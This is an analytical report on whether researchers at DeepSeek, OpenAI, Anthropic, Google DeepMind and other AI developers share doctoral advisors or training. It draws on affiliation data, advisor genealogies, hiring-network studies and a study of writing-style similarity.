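|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| All authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |

The drop from 55.2% to 53.5% means little, because the number of authors with no known affiliation rose from 22 to 85. The 2026 share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 85 had worked only in China, to 65%, if all of them had. It is probably closer to 65%. In 2025 the authors with no recorded institution had published very little, which suggests that they were junior, and a junior employee of a Chinese company most likely studied in China.

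Not all of these authors are researchers. Of the 197 people on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 only on business and compliance.

### What an affiliation can show about a doctorate

An affiliation on a paper doesn't show whether someone was a doctoral student, a visiting scholar or a salaried engineer. But doctoral students in machine learning nearly always publish, so a publication record with only Chinese affiliations is fairly good evidence that a researcher has no American doctorate.

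A US affiliation is weak evidence that an author has an American doctorate. Of the 49 authors in 2025 with US affiliations, 31 had just one year in the United States, which is too short for a doctorate. Another nine had two to four years, and nine had five or more. If earning an American doctorate leaves at least two years of US affiliations, at most 18 of the 201 authors (9%) could have one.

Even that is probably too high, because OpenAlex sometimes merges people who have the same name. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 Chinese scholars and found 87 with more than one author record and 72 with none. It also found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhang Zhiguo, probably belonging to three different people.

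The list of American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's study looks odd for a team that builds language models, because it includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company. Some of the individual careers are also hard to reconcile with College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, an online article based on the degrees listed in DeepSeek contributors' public profiles.

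| Person | Affiliations in Zegart and Johnston | Education in College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | Repeated moves between China and the US | Bachelor's and master's at Zhejiang |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years across UCLA and Optica, a US organization | Doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College, and still in the US | Doctorate at Peking |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Doctorate at Tsinghua |
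| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft Research in the UK | Doctorate at Sun Yat-sen, in a joint program with Microsoft Research Asia |

A short visit could explain one or two of these, but eight years in the United States would be hard to fit around an education in China. Guo's British affiliation may come from confusing two Microsoft laboratories. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that its matching is over 98% precise for most academic institutions but warns that matches to companies are more error-prone. It advises analysts to check every match by hand against the text printed on the paper. The 98% figure also covers only the matching of institutions, not how often two people are confused.

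There is another sign of trouble in the group that Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, the people who signed every paper in the study. It had 31 members both in 2025, when the study covered five papers, and in 2026, when it covered seven. Anyone who signed all seven must have signed the original five, so these should be the same 31 people, unless the update's stricter rule for counting authors changed who qualified. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 to 10. It seems unlikely that at least four of them gained their first foreign affiliation in about a year while contributing to DeepSeek's papers. A change in how OpenAlex matched their names is a better explanation.

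Merged records would also inflate the average of 4,108 citations behind the finding that the 80 authors with US affiliations are the most accomplished. A record that combines three people has more institutions and more citations than any of the three. Split records can make the American share too low by hiding real time abroad, but the examples above suggest that it is too high.

### Degrees of named contributors

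The Economist avoided most of these problems by checking degrees. It found that none of the core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. Liang had said in an interview that the team behind the earlier V2 model included nobody who had returned from overseas.

R1's paper names 18 core contributors, and College Towns found degrees for 12 of them. Seven have doctorates, two from Peking and one each from Tsinghua, Beihang, Wuhan, Sun Yat-sen and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Economist's finding therefore depends on treating Hong Kong, which runs its own university system, as part of China. The other five have a master's as their highest listed degree, two from Peking and one each from Tsinghua, Nanjing and Zhejiang. Doctoral training may therefore have had no direct influence on much of R1's core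 team.

The flow in the other direction is larger. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The two findings are not quite comparable, because the earlier one covers a small core team and the GPT-5 finding covers a long list that includes marketing and design staff. Some contributors with Chinese degrees may also have earned only a bachelor's in China before doing a doctorate in California.

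These figures still limit how much university training the two teams could share. Four of the 12 R1 contributors took their highest degree at Peking. If those 12 are typical of the core team, and everybody in GPT-5's 15% also took their highest degree at Peking, a random pair with one person from each team would have highest degrees from the same university about 5% of the time (0.15 × 0.33). If the 15% were instead spread across Chinese universities in the same proportions as the R1 contributors, the figure would be 2.7%. The true figure for doctorates must be even lower if many of the 72 left China after their first degree.

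American universities add almost nothing to the overlap probability. Even if we accept every affiliation in Zegart and Johnston, only two DeepSeek authors had links to Stanford University, one to Berkeley, and none to MIT. Combined with the shares of OpenAI's staff from those schools, these links contribute about 0.08%. The same three schools would contribute about 0.30% for a company that hired at random from people with American computing doctorates.

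### How many researchers return

DeepSeek might be unusual, and other Chinese developers could be hiring people with American doctorates. The two pools would mix quickly if enough researchers returned to China, but few seem to have done so. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced from 2019 to 2025, 87 stayed at American institutions, ten went to Chinese companies or universities, and three went to other countries.

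Ten people in six years is a small number, but most of them took influential positions. Two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. A professor who trained in America can pass American habits on to doctoral students who never leave China, and counting those students' degrees would not reveal this influence.

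Returning to China may also be getting more common. In The Economist's conference samples, the share of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had gone back rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The Economist compared different groups of people at each date, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, so both results can be right.

China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View* estimates when researchers finished their doctorates from their profiles on OpenReview, a site that conferences use for peer review. It suggests that people who return to China typically do so seven to ten years after the doctorate. If so, many recent graduates have yet to decide whether to return. Of the 1,480 people in its 2025 cohort, 596, or about 40%, trained in China. The cohort may seem much more international than DeepSeek's core team because it covers "Chinese-affiliated" researchers, not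 just employees of Chinese developers, and because some of the other 60% may have profiles that name no doctoral university.

### Tsinghua's research groups and the companies they fed

A separate Chinese pool could also be concentrated in a few institutions. Among the 201 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations in 2025, 21 had links to Peking (10%), 16 to Tsinghua (8%), and ten each to Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing (5%). Zhejiang, where Liang studied, ranked no higher than those two, so it had at most ten. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most, with 53, but that total combines 153 affiliated institutions, and only 18 authors had links to the academy itself.

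Peking's 10% is somewhat higher than Stanford's 6.4% of OpenAI's staff, although one figure is based on affiliations and the other on degrees. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek recruits from a few Chinese universities about as much as OpenAI does from a few American ones.

Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, is much more closely tied to a single research group. According to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), Zhipu began in 2019 as a company incubated at Tsinghua. Caproasia, a financial news site, names two Tsinghua professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, as its founders. A June 2026 stock-exchange notice from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's formal name, still lists Li as a director.

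On his university page, Tang writes that he and a large research team developed GLM-130B and then ChatGLM, which he compares to OpenAI's GPT series. He also invites students to work with him on artificial general intelligence. His research group and a frontier developer overlap so heavily that an assessor could hardly separate their influence.

Tang also co-authored papers with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, including the 2022 paper that introduced GLM and a 2023 paper on a code-writing model. Zhipu and Moonshot now compete but have roots in the same research. Tang was only Yang's co-author, not his doctoral advisor.

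The connection to DeepSeek is weaker. College Towns lists the Tsinghua professor Minlie Huang among the people who advised or worked with members of DeepSeek's team. Huang and Tang have written several papers together, including one on SafetyBench, a test of language-model safety. If the test had a blind spot, people around two rival companies could have picked it up from the same source. There is no evidence that this happened, but an assessor should check for this kind of link.

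Such paths are hard to trace by name alone. Tang's list includes papers with a Xiaokang Zhang, and one of R1's core contributors has the same name. College Towns could not find the R1 contributor's degrees, so the two may or may not be the same person.

These biographies cover founders and professors. They don't show where the rest of Zhipu's or Moonshot's researchers trained. Finding out would require searching person by person, as College Towns did for R1.

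### Where the advisors trained

Researchers with Chinese doctorates could still have received Western training indirectly, if their professors had studied in the West. College Towns mostly did not find this, contrary to its initial expectation. It traced 13 people whom members of DeepSeek's team named as graduate-school advisors or collaborators. Of the six on the faculty at Peking or Tsinghua, only one had a foreign doctorate, from Tokyo.

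Counting American employers as well as American doctorates raises the number with American ties to six of the 13. Four had worked for Microsoft's research arm, three of them at Microsoft Research Asia, its laboratory in Beijing, and one of the four had a doctorate from Cornell. The other two were professors at American universities, with American doctorates. The list is incomplete, since it depends on whom people chose to mention online, and it mixes formal advisors with informal mentors.

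Microsoft Research Asia can train researchers even though it doesn't award degrees. Daya Guo's doctorate was a joint program between the lab and Sun Yat-sen University, and Zhenda Xie interned at the lab while at Tsinghua. Both would count as wholly Chinese-trained in a table of universities, although they received part of their training at an American company.

Yang's American link is more direct. NVIDIA's *Zhilin Yang*, a biography from his student days, and Siebel Scholars' *Zhilin Yang* both name Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen as his advisors at Carnegie Mellon. Neither biography covers Salakhutdinov's training, but it is well known in the field that he took his doctorate at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer whose students went on to several Western developers. An assessor should confirm this from Salakhutdinov's thesis before relying on it.

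That makes Yang an academic grandchild of Hinton, so a count of shared advisors would show no match between him and Hinton's students. It is an open question whether habits survive two generations of supervision, and Yang's second advisor, Cohen, may have influenced him just as much. The link also concerns only one person, although as founder he has more influence than most over how a company works.

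### A separate population that reads the same papers

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. This is close to true of R1's core team, but too strong a claim about Chinese developers in general, because Moonshot's founder trained in Pittsburgh.

The Chinese and American research communities are closely connected, as Sheehan and Zhuang say, but their strongest ties may not be doctoral. Researchers in both countries submit to the same conferences and must satisfy the same reviewers. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* reports that at ICLR, one of the field's three leading conferences, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021 but only narrowly in 2025. Students in either country can learn what reviewers will accept, which is a large part of research training.

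Chinese developers could apply this common reading to their models without having studied under an American professor. DeepSeek adjusted its first chat model with direct preference optimization, a published method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It also released smaller versions of R1 built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Tang's team trained ChatGLM with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI had done with its own chat models.

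However, DeepSeek's researchers did not accept everything they read. In their first paper, they noted that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size and data, and they ran their own study. They also designed a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, to make their models cheaper to run. Researchers who trained separately may be more willing to recheck accepted results, but a tight budget would also encourage this.

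This evidence suggests that DeepSeek's core team overlaps little with American developers' researchers in doctoral training but draws on closely related research literature. Comparing their models can therefore help assessors trace the causes of faults. If DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's fail in the same way, shared doctoral training is an unlikely cause, and an assessor should look first at published methods, training data and copied model outputs. If a fault appears in several American systems but not in DeepSeek's, shared doctoral training becomes a possible cause, along with differences in language, regulation and customers.

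## Tracing shared advisors across rival companies

Among Western developers, researchers who had the same advisor are easy to find. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who has led safety research at OpenAI and at Anthropic, both wrote their doctoral theses under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence. Measuring how common such links are is much harder. No developer publishes its researchers' advisors, so an assessor has to look up each researcher individually and then estimate how many links would occur by chance.

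### Building the record

1. Take the named contributors to one model from each company, and fix the list before looking up any advisor.
2. Find each contributor's doctoral thesis and copy the advisor's name from the title page.
3. Look for co-advisors in a second source, such as the notice of the thesis defense.
4. Put postdoctoral mentors, internship hosts and master's supervisors in columns of their own.
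5. Write down each employer with the dates of employment, or at least the date of the source.
6. Mark every gap, and keep people who have no doctorate apart from people whose advisor is unknown.

A search that starts from a famous professor nearly always finds former students at AI companies, but it does not show how many researchers at those companies had other advisors.

Legg's thesis shows why identifying co-advisors takes a second source. The title page names Hutter alone as supervisor and lists Jürgen Schmidhuber as a committee member (Legg, 2008), but the university's notice of the defense lists Schmidhuber as co-advisor (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). An assessor who read only the title page would miss every link between Legg and Schmidhuber's other students.

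Co-advisors can cause the same double counting as double degrees, so it is safer to list every pair with one person from each company and mark whether the two shared at least one advisor.

The *People* page of Stanford's ILIAD lab, Dorsa Sadigh's robotics group, is close to an ideal record because it gives dates, co-advisors and a next job for most former members. Of the lab's ten doctoral graduates, two went to Anthropic and one to Google DeepMind, which makes two pairs of academic siblings at rival companies. A postdoc and a master's student also went to Google DeepMind. Counting them as Sadigh's "students" would raise the number of pairs to six, although the postdoc was in the lab only from 2024 to 2025.

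Job titles go out of date quickly. Stanford's page of Andrew Ng's former students still lists Pieter Abbeel as an assistant professor at Berkeley, whereas CITRIS's *Pieter Abbeel* lists him as a full professor and co-director of Berkeley's AI lab. That error is harmless, but a similarly outdated entry for Abbeel's student John Schulman would place him at the wrong company. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines, a startup led by former OpenAI staff, early in 2025. Without dates, his two job changes could be mistaken for a link among three companies.

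### What each kind of source leaves out

Theses are the best evidence of who supervised whom, but finding hundreds of them takes time. Professors' own lists of former students are quicker to use. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students* lists 38 people from 1987 to 2016 with their thesis titles, and co-advisors for eight of them, but not their employers. Hinton averaged about 1.3 graduates a year, nearly three times the median rate for a computing department. The list confirms that Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who advised Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, finished under Hinton in 2009.

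News articles about the same group are less precise. U of T News' *Six degrees of separation* profiles some of the researchers Hinton influenced, so it includes Yann LeCun, who was his postdoc, alongside former doctoral students. It refers to Alex Krizhevsky as one of Hinton's graduate students, but Krizhevsky is not on Hinton's list of doctorates. It also dates Richard Zemel's doctorate to 1993, while Hinton gives 1994.

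The Mathematics Genealogy Project is an online database of advisors and students that accepts submissions from the public. It lists universities and years, covers only doctorates, and is incomplete. Its page *Pieter Abbeel* lists 11 students and 11 descendants. It omits Chelsea Finn, now a Stanford professor, whom Abbeel and Sergey Levine co-advised. Adding Finn and the 14 former doctoral students on her group's page would raise Abbeel's descendants from 11 to 26. The database can therefore support a link between two researchers, but a missing name is not evidence that they had different advisors.

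Academic Tree is riskier to use for this purpose because it covers more kinds of relationship. Its page for Michael Jordan, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, includes both Ng and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Ng was Jordan's doctoral student, but Bengio earned his doctorate at McGill and later worked with Jordan as a postdoc. Reading every link on the page as doctoral supervision would wrongly make Ng and Bengio academic siblings, and their students at rival companies academic cousins. The page also lists Ng twice, with Honglak Lee under both entries.

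Family trees that circulate online without sources tend to combine all these problems. Ian Goodfellow, who invented a well-known method of generating images, earned his doctorate at Montreal under Bengio. He also appears on Ng's Stanford page, among 17 people with no thesis listed. A tree that shows both links as parent and child would place him in two doctoral groups, though he belongs only to Bengio's. Levine was Abbeel's postdoc before co-advising Finn with him, so a tree that doesn't distinguish postdocs from doctoral students would show Finn as both Abbeel's student and, through Levine, his grandstudent.

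Long chains of advisors are also easy to overinterpret, because they will usually contain some ancestor whose work seems related to a descendant's. For example, Academic Tree traces Jordan's academic ancestry back to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how rewards shape behavior, and Abbeel and Schulman both worked on training machines by reward.

### Links between rival companies

The table covers some of the groups that come up most often. It lists the employers of Finn's students as of June 2026 and the first employers of Sadigh's students after the doctorate. Links marked "check thesis" in the last column are common knowledge in the field, but an assessor should confirm them before relying on them.

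| Advisor | Student | Doctorate | Later employers | Source for the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Toronto | Ilya Sutskever | 2012 | Google; OpenAI, 2015–24; Safe Superintelligence | University of Toronto |
| Hinton, Toronto | Vlad Mnih | 2013 | DeepMind | University of Toronto |
| Hinton, Toronto | George Dahl | 2015 | Google | University of Toronto |
| Bengio, Montreal | Ian Goodfellow | 2014 | Google; OpenAI; Apple; DeepMind | Check thesis |
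| Ng, Stanford | Pieter Abbeel | 2008 | Berkeley | Stanford |
| Abbeel, Berkeley | John Schulman | 2016 | OpenAI; Anthropic, 2024; Thinking Machines, 2025 | Mathematics Genealogy Project |
| Abbeel and Levine, Berkeley | Chelsea Finn | 2018 | Stanford | Check thesis |
| Finn, Stanford | Eric Mitchell | Not listed | OpenAI | Stanford's IRIS Lab |
| Finn, Stanford | Annie Xie, Allan Zhou, Archit Sharma | Not listed | Google DeepMind | Stanford's IRIS Lab |
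| Finn, Stanford | Rafael Rafailov | Not listed | Thinking Machines | Stanford's IRIS Lab |
| Sadigh, Stanford | Minae Kwon | 2023 | Anthropic | Stanford's ILIAD lab |
| Sadigh and Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Andy Shih | 2024 | Anthropic | Stanford's ILIAD lab |
| Sadigh and Jeannette Bohg, Stanford | Priya Sundaresan | 2026 | Google DeepMind | Stanford's ILIAD lab |
| Hutter and Schmidhuber, Lugano | Shane Legg | 2008 | DeepMind, from 2010 | USI |
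| Hutter, Australian National University | Jan Leike | 2016 | DeepMind; OpenAI, 2021–24; Anthropic | Check thesis |

Finn's group currently has the most links between rival companies. She leads Stanford's IRIS Lab, whose *Lab Members* page lists 14 former doctoral students, with one at OpenAI, three at Google DeepMind and one at Thinking Machines. Those five form seven pairs of academic siblings at rival companies. (The page lists another at "Google", which may mean Google DeepMind.) Mitchell, Sharma and Rafailov led the paper that introduced direct preference optimization, the method DeepSeek used on its first chat model. The page doesn't list co-advisors, and some of these students may have learned as much from someone else.

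Counting researchers by university misses several of these connections. Schulman has a Berkeley doctorate and Mitchell a Stanford one, but Abbeel, who trained at Stanford, advised Schulman and also advised Mitchell's advisor. Legg and Leike finished their doctorates eight years apart on different continents, so comparing their universities would show no link between them.

Hutter's influence also continues. He moved to DeepMind in 2019 and is a senior researcher there, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. The publication database dblp lists him and Leike as co-authors of a 2025 paper. Legg and Leike both worked at DeepMind, so if they approach a problem in the same way, the cause could be their training or later contact with Hutter or each other.

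Oxford's doctoral graduates are harder to trace. Yee Whye Teh, who finished his doctorate under Hinton in 2003, became a professor there and also a researcher at DeepMind, so his Oxford students are Hinton's academic grandchildren. A group like his is a gap in the record until someone has matched its graduates to their employers.

The table favors well-connected groups because it began with professors whose students are known to work at AI companies. But as of the latest dates it shows, no advisor in it has one former student at OpenAI and another at Anthropic. A fuller search would probably find some, but if such links were very common, this table should have included at least one.

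The number of shared-advisor pairs is also very small relative to the companies' size. Finn's former students form three pairs with one person at OpenAI and the other at Google DeepMind. If OpenAI has 175 researchers and Google DeepMind has 801, both toward the low end of the published estimates, there are about 140,000 possible pairs, and three is 0.002% of them. For 1% of pairs to share an advisor, there would have to be about 1,400 such pairs, the equivalent of 467 groups like Finn's. Sharing an advisor is therefore very unlikely to be typical of researchers at these two companies. If doctoral groups matter to shared risk, it is probably because a few of their graduates have unusual influence.

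### Leaders who trained elsewhere

Some of the most influential people at these companies have no connection to the groups in the table. Several of Anthropic's founders came from physics. Dario Amodei earned his doctorate at Princeton, Jared Kaplan at Harvard and Sam McCandlish at Stanford. Chris Olah, another founder and a pioneer of research into the inner workings of neural networks, has no university degree. A count by university would match McCandlish with every Stanford graduate at OpenAI, even though a Stanford physics doctorate involves different training from a doctorate in Finn's or Sadigh's group.

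An assessor should keep physicists and people without doctorates in the total. Suppose 40% of the researchers at one company and 50% at another have machine-learning doctorates, and 2% of the pairs formed by taking one of these researchers from each company share an advisor. If no other pairs do, the figure for the companies as a whole is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2%, or 0.4%. Counting only the researchers with machine-learning doctorates would make the overlap look five times as large.

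These leaders still have research ties to their rivals. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* includes papers from 2017 and 2018 that Legg and Leike, then at DeepMind, wrote with Amodei, then at OpenAI. They worked on teaching AI systems from human judgments, an approach that every major chatbot developer later adopted. This collaboration began years before Anthropic existed, and a record of doctoral advisors would not show it.

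### Where the advisors trained

Researchers with different advisors may still have something in common if those advisors trained at the same few places. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of American professors' training. It uses employment records for 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of the universities. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford together trained 13.8% of them.

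CU Boulder's *A handful of universities may control flow of ideas, people in academia* (2022) reports that five universities trained one in eight of all tenure-track faculty. That is slightly too high, because the underlying figure of 13.8% excludes professors who trained abroad or have no doctorate. Among everyone in the study, the share is about 11%. The study covers every subject from nursing to history, so it is only a rough guide to the people who supervise AI researchers.

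Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) report in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* that 18 of the 205 departments that grant computing doctorates in the United States and Canada trained half of the professors in their data. Clauset (2015), who led the original study of these hiring records, gives the same number. The records date from the 2011–12 academic year, when many of today's frontier researchers were students or soon would be.

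The estimate that 18 departments trained half of computing professors may cover only professors who trained inside the network. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) puts that group at roughly 87% of the total. If the estimate leaves out the other 13%, the 18 departments trained about 44% of all computing professors.

Given these numbers, the effective number of schools is at most about 66. That would require the 18 departments to have trained equal shares of half the professors and the other 187 to have trained equal shares of the rest, making the sum of squared shares about 0.0152. Any less even split would give a lower effective number. For new American computing doctorates in 2024, the effective number was between 71 and 129, so the professors came from a narrower set of schools than their students now do, although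 the two figures are more than a decade apart.

If two researchers at rival companies had advisors picked at random from all computing professors, the chance that both advisors came from the 18 departments would be one in four. The chance that both came from the same department could be as low as 1.5%. The true figure for AI is probably higher, since leading departments hire mostly from one another. Way and colleagues, who measured a department's prestige by how well it places its own graduates, found that only 12% of computing professors worked in a more prestigious department than the one that trained them.

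Morgan and colleagues also tested whether professors carry research topics with them when they change departments. They searched the titles of about 200,000 papers for five topics and noted who first worked on each topic in each department. In 88 of 241 cases (37%), that person was a new professor who had already worked on the topic elsewhere. They then shuffled the paper titles to see how often this would happen by chance. For mechanism design, a branch of economics and computing, hiring accounted for 48% of adoptions, compared with 21% expected by chance. For deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's AI models, hiring accounted for 35%, compared with 34% expected by chance.

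The deep-learning result counts against the view that the field's ideas spread mainly from advisor to student. Departments seem to have taken up deep learning because it was popular, much as DeepSeek's researchers took up methods they had read about. The test could have missed some cases, because it relied on keywords in titles and an incomplete set of professors. It also tracked only topics, and a professor's standards of evidence may spread differently.

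### Why being two steps from Hinton proves little

More connections appear with each generation of advisors traced back, and eventually nearly everyone has one. People in AI sometimes say everybody in the field is two steps from Hinton. This may well be true, but it would be nearly true of other well-connected professors too.

Suppose a field has 5,000 researchers with 20 links each to advisors, students, co-authors and former colleagues. One famous professor has 150 links, and all the links fall at random. The professor's 150 contacts have 19 other links each, or 2,850 in total, and some of those lead to the same people. The share of the field that they reach is about

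1 − e^(−2,850/5,000) ≈ 43%

With direct contacts included, about 45% of this invented field is within two steps of the professor and nearly everyone is within three, even though nobody in it has inherited ideas from anybody else. If only doctoral supervision counts, and the professor has 38 students who each supervise five more, 228 people are within two steps, or less than 5% of the field. Anyone who quotes a number of steps should therefore say which links they counted.

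Real networks have even more short paths from the most prestigious departments. Morgan and colleagues found that the more prestigious a computing department was, the fewer steps separated it, on average, from all the others. A company's researcher will therefore normally have a short path to a leading department, as will people in the field who never worked on frontier AI.

Researchers of the same age and specialty who work elsewhere would be a useful comparison group. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers are closer to Hinton than that group is, counting the same kinds of link, the difference needs explaining. Repeating the count with another professor who supervised about as many students would also be useful.

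Wapman and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling each hiring network 1,000 times without changing how many graduates each university placed or how many professors it hired. The real networks had steeper hierarchies than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields, so the size of the big producers didn't fully explain the pattern. Readers can download the networks for practice from the online catalog Netzschleuder (2022).

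It matters that the shuffle keeps those totals. In *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021) simulated departments that picked new professors in various ways. When more than half of the hires came from universities chosen purely at random, the simulation never reproduced the inequality in the real data. A comparison that gives every university or advisor an equal chance would therefore make almost any real company look suspiciously concentrated.

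For advisors, the assessor would keep each advisor's number of graduates and each company's number of hires, and shuffle which graduate went where. The average result is easy to calculate. If an advisor has n graduates, and two companies hire fractions a and b of all comparable graduates, then

expected sibling pairs ≈ n(n − 1) × a × b

Finn's page lists 14 former doctoral students. If OpenAI hired 5% of comparable graduates and Google DeepMind hired 10% (both figures are invented), chance alone would produce about 0.9 pairs with one student at each company (14 × 13 × 0.05 × 0.10), compared with the actual three.

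The gap between three pairs and the average of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it may look, because a single graduate can change the count by several pairs. One more graduate at OpenAI would have doubled it to six, and one fewer would have cut it to zero. The assessor therefore needs the full distribution of shuffled results as well as the average. Finn's students also work on robotics and machine learning, which Google DeepMind recruits for heavily, so the shuffle should exchange graduates only with others of the same specialty and year. Most importantly, the assessor has to draw the groups from the list of contributors. Finn's group is in the table because its graduates were already known to work at rival companies, and a group picked for that reason will exceed the average regardless of how the companies hire.

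## Testing whether doctoral training leaves a lasting mark

Hutter advised both Legg and Leike, but that doesn't show that they approach problems in the same way. Even if they do, whatever drew them to him may have made them alike before he taught them anything.

Besides selection and influence, advisors and students may be alike because they work in the same field, write papers together or stay in touch for years. Testing each explanation requires a separate comparison.

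| Possible reason for the resemblance | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Same field | Random pairs of people from that field |
| Joint papers | The same two people, using only papers they wrote separately |
| Same university | Graduates of that university who had different advisors |
| Contact after the doctorate | Students who stopped working with the advisor when they graduated |
| Selection | The students' work before they met the advisor, or students assigned to advisors by chance |

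The comparison that tests for selection is the hardest to arrange, because universities don't assign doctoral advisors at random and few students have published much before they start.

### Writing style

The most direct evidence concerns how researchers write. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (Manzo, 2026) uses advisor–student links from the Mathematics Genealogy Project to study 5,803 people who had each written at least two papers alone. It compares only these solo papers, so any resemblance can't come from writing together. The papers all date from before 2024, to limit the effect of chatbots on people's prose.

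A language model trained to recognize authors converted each person's abstracts into a list of 1,536 numbers. Manzo calculated the cosine distance between the lists for each pair of people, which is zero if the lists point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. For a baseline, Manzo replaced one member of each pair with a random author from the same field and repeated this 1,000 times. Manzo checked the results with two freely available models, LUAR and StyleDistance.

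| Pair | Number of pairs | Mean distance | Closer than baseline, main model | LUAR | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor and student | 2,501 | 0.0501 | 39.9% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Academic siblings, same university | 6,038 | 0.0531 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Academic siblings, different universities | 8,360 | 0.0578 | 30.4% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Same university, no advisor link | 57,250 | 0.0798 | 3.2% | −1.0% | −0.6% |

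Two halves of one author's papers were 0.0295 apart on average, and random pairs of authors from the same field were about 0.083 apart. On a scale where random pairs are at 0% and the same author is at 100%, an advisor and a student were at about 60%. StyleDistance, a model trained to ignore subject matter, gives nearly the same figure on this scale, although its raw percentage is much lower. The models' results differ more for academic siblings from different universities, who were at 47% in the main model and 24% in StyleDistance.

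These results favor the doctoral group over the university as the unit to count. People who shared only a university and a field wrote hardly more alike than strangers, and no more alike at all according to the two open models. Siblings who trained at different universities, as Legg and Leike did, still wrote noticeably alike. Having the university in common as well added less than four percentage points in the main model. If habits of research spread the way habits of writing do, a count of Stanford graduates at two companies would miss most of what the companies share. (The university pairs may have graduated decades apart, though, so this comparison could miss a habit that a department taught for only a few years.)

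Subject matter explains part of the resemblance. Advisors and students who wrote in different fields (473 pairs) were 26.7% closer than the baseline, compared with 43.2% for pairs in the same field. Native language probably explains some of it too. As a rough test, Manzo compared unrelated people in the same field who had the same surname, and found them 18.1% closer than random pairs. Even if a shared language background made every pair of siblings from different universities that much closer, about 12 of their 30 points would remain.

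### How much of the resemblance lasts

For 1,286 pairs, the student had written at least four dated papers alone, so Manzo could compare the earlier half and the later half with the advisor's writing. The average distance rose from 0.0526 to 0.0563. With a baseline of 0.083, the student was 0.0304 closer to the advisor than a stranger would be in the early papers and 0.0267 closer in the later ones:

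(0.083 − 0.0563) / (0.083 − 0.0526) ≈ 88%

Nearly nine tenths of the closeness remained in the later half of the papers. The confidence interval for the change in distance gives a range of about 85% to 91%, and a baseline of 0.080 would lower the central estimate only to 86%. But the split is by order of papers, not by years since the doctorate. People in the sample had fewer than six papers on average, so for some, the later half may have come only a few years after graduation.

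Manzo goes too far in taking the slight drift away from the advisor as refuting the idea that students choose advisors who already write like them. Students who resembled their advisors from the start could also drift away as they got older, and academic prose changes over time, which would separate a student's later papers from an older advisor's writing in any case. The sibling result has the same weakness, because two students could have chosen the same advisor for the same reasons. Essays or theses written before the doctorate would help settle the question.

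The sample also differs greatly from a frontier developer's staff. It is 71% mathematicians and 8% computer scientists, and a computer scientist with two sole-authored papers is unusual in a field where most papers have several authors. Manzo withheld one paper by each of 2,881 authors and had the main model guess who wrote it. Of its 1,559 wrong guesses, 125 named the true author's advisor, student, academic sibling or a graduate of the same university, 11 times as many as expected by chance. Among computer scientists the figure was 16.6 times, which hints that the pattern extends to computing, but it probably depends on a small number of guesses because the sample includes so few of them.

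A more basic limit is that people with similar writing styles can still make different judgements, for example about whether a high test score shows that a model is safe.

### Influence that the student did not choose

In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang avoided selection effects by randomly assigning students in an entrepreneurship class to mentors who were or were not entrepreneurs. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents had not been entrepreneurs. A mentor can therefore change what students do later, at least when the choice is as visible as a career and the students have had little earlier exposure to it. The class differed from a doctorate in that it was much shorter and students did not choose their mentors.

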